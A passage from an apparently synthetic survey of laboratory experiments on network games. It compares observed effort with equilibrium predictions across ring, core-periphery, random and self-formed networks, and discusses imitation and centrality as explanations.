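| Two clusters, 15 positions | Well connected | 38 | 39.2 |
| | Middle | 28 | 29.9 |
| | Outer | 28 | 27.9 |
| Two clusters, 21 positions | Well connected | 77–78 | 79.0–79.4 |
| | Next to the middle | 38 | 40.8 |
| | Middle | 33 | 39.0 |
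| | Outer | 33 | 34.6 |

On the ring, people's effort was 17 percent above the equilibrium, about halfway between the equilibrium and the effort of 33 that would maximise total payoff. In the two larger networks, average effort was close to the equilibrium and the differences were not statistically significant. But with only six sessions per network, such tests could easily miss moderate differences. The journal version, Gallo and Yan (2023), has the same main conclusions.

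The network with 21 positions also tests whether people respond to centrality or just to their number of links. In equilibrium, the middle player, who has two links, exerts the same effort as an outer player, who has one. But people in the middle position behaved much like their neighbors, who also have two links. Gallo and Yan conclude that people respond mostly to their number of links.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested both complements and substitutes on two networks of 25 players, with eight sessions per treatment. One network had five core players, all linked to each other, and 20 peripheral players with one link each. The other was random. The slope in the table is the average increase in action when the equilibrium action rises by one unit, so perfect equilibrium play would give a slope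 of 1.

| Network | β | Slope | Average payoff compared with equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core and periphery | −0.1 | 0.88 | Lower |
| Core and periphery | 0.1 | 0.67 | Lower |
| Random | −0.1 | 0.68 | Lower |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.65 | Higher |

People in more central positions chose higher actions under complements and lower actions under substitutes, as the theory predicts, but the differences between positions were smaller than predicted. In the core-periphery network with complements, the fitted averages are about 21.3 for the core and 12.9 for the periphery, compared with equilibrium actions of 25 and 12.5. Weaker interaction alone would not explain both averages, because a β of about 0.085 would give 21.2 for the core but only 11.8 for the periphery.

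Choi and colleagues propose that people copy successful players in similar positions. A simple version of this rule predicts 21.2 and 12.1 in the same network. In all four treatments, imitation also predicted individual choices better than best responses to the previous round did. But the slopes stayed below 1 even when the experimenters hid other people's payoffs, which makes it much harder to copy the most successful players. *Behavioral Attenuation in Networks* offers the broader explanation that people adjust too little to the differences between positions and lean towards choices that generally earn high payoffs.

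If people imitate players in similar positions, unlinked players' actions may move together, and the covariance method could wrongly indicate a link between them. Choi and colleagues also ran a treatment in which centrality and the number of links rank players differently. Players' actions followed centrality, contrary to Gallo and Yan's conclusion.

Both experiments give every player the same incentive. Equal incentives contain only the constant pattern on the ring and two of the 25 components in the core-periphery network. So neither experiment shows how people respond along the other components, or whether the covariance of their actions follows the formula.

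When people choose their own links, they depart further from equilibrium. In *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, Horváth (2024) found that people exerted more than the equilibrium effort for the network they had formed, but earned less than in the full equilibrium because they created too few links. *A comment on "Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games"*, a replication by Alapini, Djima and Zhazhin (2026), reports effort 38 to 97 percent above equilibrium across five treatments. Groups of five linked all their members to one another in about a quarter of the final rounds, but groups of nine almost never did.
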